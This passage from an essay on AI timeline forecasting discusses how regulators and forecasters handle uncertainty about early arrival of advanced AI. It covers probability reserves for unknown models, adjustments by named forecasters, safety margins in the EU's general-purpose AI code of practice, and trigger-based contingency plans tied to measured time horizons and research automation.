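A public plan for early arrival may also bring that arrival forward. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's Law, an observation about the growing number of transistors on chips that became a target companies coordinated to meet. Optimistic forecasts can attract money and talent, which speeds up development. The regulator can reduce this effect by describing 2028 as a date it wants to be prepared for, while keeping 2032 as its forecast.

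### Probability

A forecaster can also reserve some probability for models that nobody has built, as Cotra did with the 10% she assigned to none of the biological anchors. Let r be the reserved share and p the chance of arrival by some date according to the existing models. If the forecaster knows nothing about the missing models, the chance of arrival lies between (1 − r)p and (1 − r)p + r. If p is 70% and r is 20%, the range is 56% to 76%. To give a single figure, the forecaster has to guess the chance of arrival under the missing models.

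Forecasters already do this by hand. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, which are towards the lower end of the ranges that a 20% reserve would give. He saw new tests as a reason for an earlier date, because they suggested that AI systems already had good judgment about which research to pursue. But he thought that poor reasoning or misaligned behaviour might slow progress, and that unknown problems should also push the median later.

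He was more systematic about the time from an Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. The model leaves out automated work on chips and the general economy, which would shorten this period, so in each simulation he capped it at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. The model may also leave out steps that nobody can speed up, so with 25% probability he set a minimum of six months. Readers can rerun these rules and object to a particular number, which is much harder with a general adjustment "for unknowns".

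Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the model behind *AI 2027*. That model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He also lengthened the new model's forecast, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested it better. Since November, however, the project's forecasters have expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027. If they are right, both dates were too late, and the model's was closer.

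One reversed verdict is weak evidence about whether such adjustments help on average, and there are no resolved long-range forecasts to show how much probability to hold in reserve. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as past predictions that had failed. That is a reason to hold a substantial reserve, but it isn't enough to determine whether the reserve should be 10% or 40%.

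Both Halstead and Lifland moved their dates later, but a regulator who worries about early arrival would want an adjustment toward earlier dates. Halstead's adjustment lowers the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 by ten percentage points, so a plan based on it allows less for early arrival. The prudent direction for a bank depends on its position. It should assume a low price for a contract it owns and a high price for one it has to buy back. A forecaster has no such position, so he should put the missing probability where he thinks it belongs and leave it to the regulator to add a reserve of time.

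The regulator must then avoid counting the same danger twice. In the five-model example, a cautious official might take the earliest model, whose median is 2029, and then use that model's 10% date, the start of 2028. Each step seems like an ordinary margin, but the pooled chance of arrival by then is 2.5%, so together they amount to a 97.5% standard, the kind of excess the banks complained about. Applying Halstead's adjustment again to his published figures would be a similar mistake. Those figures already allow for the model's mistakes, and a second adjustment would lower the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 60% to 52%.

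The bank regulation avoids double counting by including only the excess over adjustments already made for the same uncertainty. Anyone who passes on an AI forecast could follow that rule by publishing the model's raw figure, the adjustment and the reason for it, as Halstead did. The next user would then know how much remains to be added.

### Safety margins in the EU's AI code

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies the idea to AI developers. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a system can do, and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for systems improving after testing, tests missing some of what a system can do, and people getting around safeguards. The companies also promise to estimate when one of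 their systems will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution.

The code sets no confidence level for the margin. European banks have a 90% confidence standard and a list of permitted data sources, and their adjustments still varied enough for the EBA to propose tighter rules. The margins AI companies set for themselves will probably vary more.

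Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any system with a time horizon above 30 hours at 50% success. To keep a numerical margin, it applies that threshold to the 90% point of the estimate instead of the central value. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, well below the threshold, but the interval around it reaches 66 hours. If the upper part of that interval follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% point is about 37 hours, and the company would need the safeguards now. At a doubling time of four months, the margin between 12 and 37 hours equals about six and a half months of progress. A company that releases a system three months after testing it would use up nearly half of that margin.

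### Plans with triggers

RAND's alternative is to hold a smaller reserve and react faster. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to write contingency plans for early arrival and to name in advance the events that would make them reconsider. They would time each kind of action by the evidence relevant to it. Safety and security measures would depend on measured capabilities and whether these give attackers an advantage, while help for workers could wait for visible effects on jobs. Investment in innovation would continue regardless of when advanced AI is expected. Two of their triggers are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. If either appeared, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their later arrival dates.

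Compared with a fixed reserve, a trigger saves money if AI arrives late, but it works only if it comes early enough. Suppose the trigger is a time horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, and the horizon keeps doubling every four months. A horizon of one work-year, which Kokotajlo assumed in April would be enough for an Automated Coder, would follow about 19 months later. If each doubling took 90% as long as the one before, the gap would be about 16 months. Reaching Lifland's threshold of 125 work-years would take nearly four years if the doubling time stayed at four months. A government that needs one year to act could rely on this trigger under all three assumptions, but one that needs two years could rely on it only if Lifland is right. The government therefore still has to allow time for the models' disagreement when it sets the trigger.

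It can also be hard to tell whether a trigger has fired. If AI makes research at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimated in November, the formula in METR's simple model implies that AI does at least 41% of the research. The share must be higher if computing power also limits research, because labour would then have to speed up by a factor of more than 1.7. The 50% trigger may therefore have fired already, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

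Sarma and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty. They want AI companies to measure how much of their own research is automated, in a standard form that they could share if they needed to coordinate. But they expect each company to hesitate to go first, for fear of competitors and regulators. They also think yearly assessments are too slow if powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

Until better measurements exist, a planner can apply the banks' method to the trigger itself and act when there is a 10% chance that the horizon has reached 80 hours. If measurements are as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 90th percentile is about three times the central estimate, the planner would act at a measured horizon of about 26 hours. That is roughly six and a half months earlier than waiting for a measured horizon of 80 hours. On the exponential curve with Kokotajlo's bar, it would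 give a government that needs two years to prepare about 25 months.
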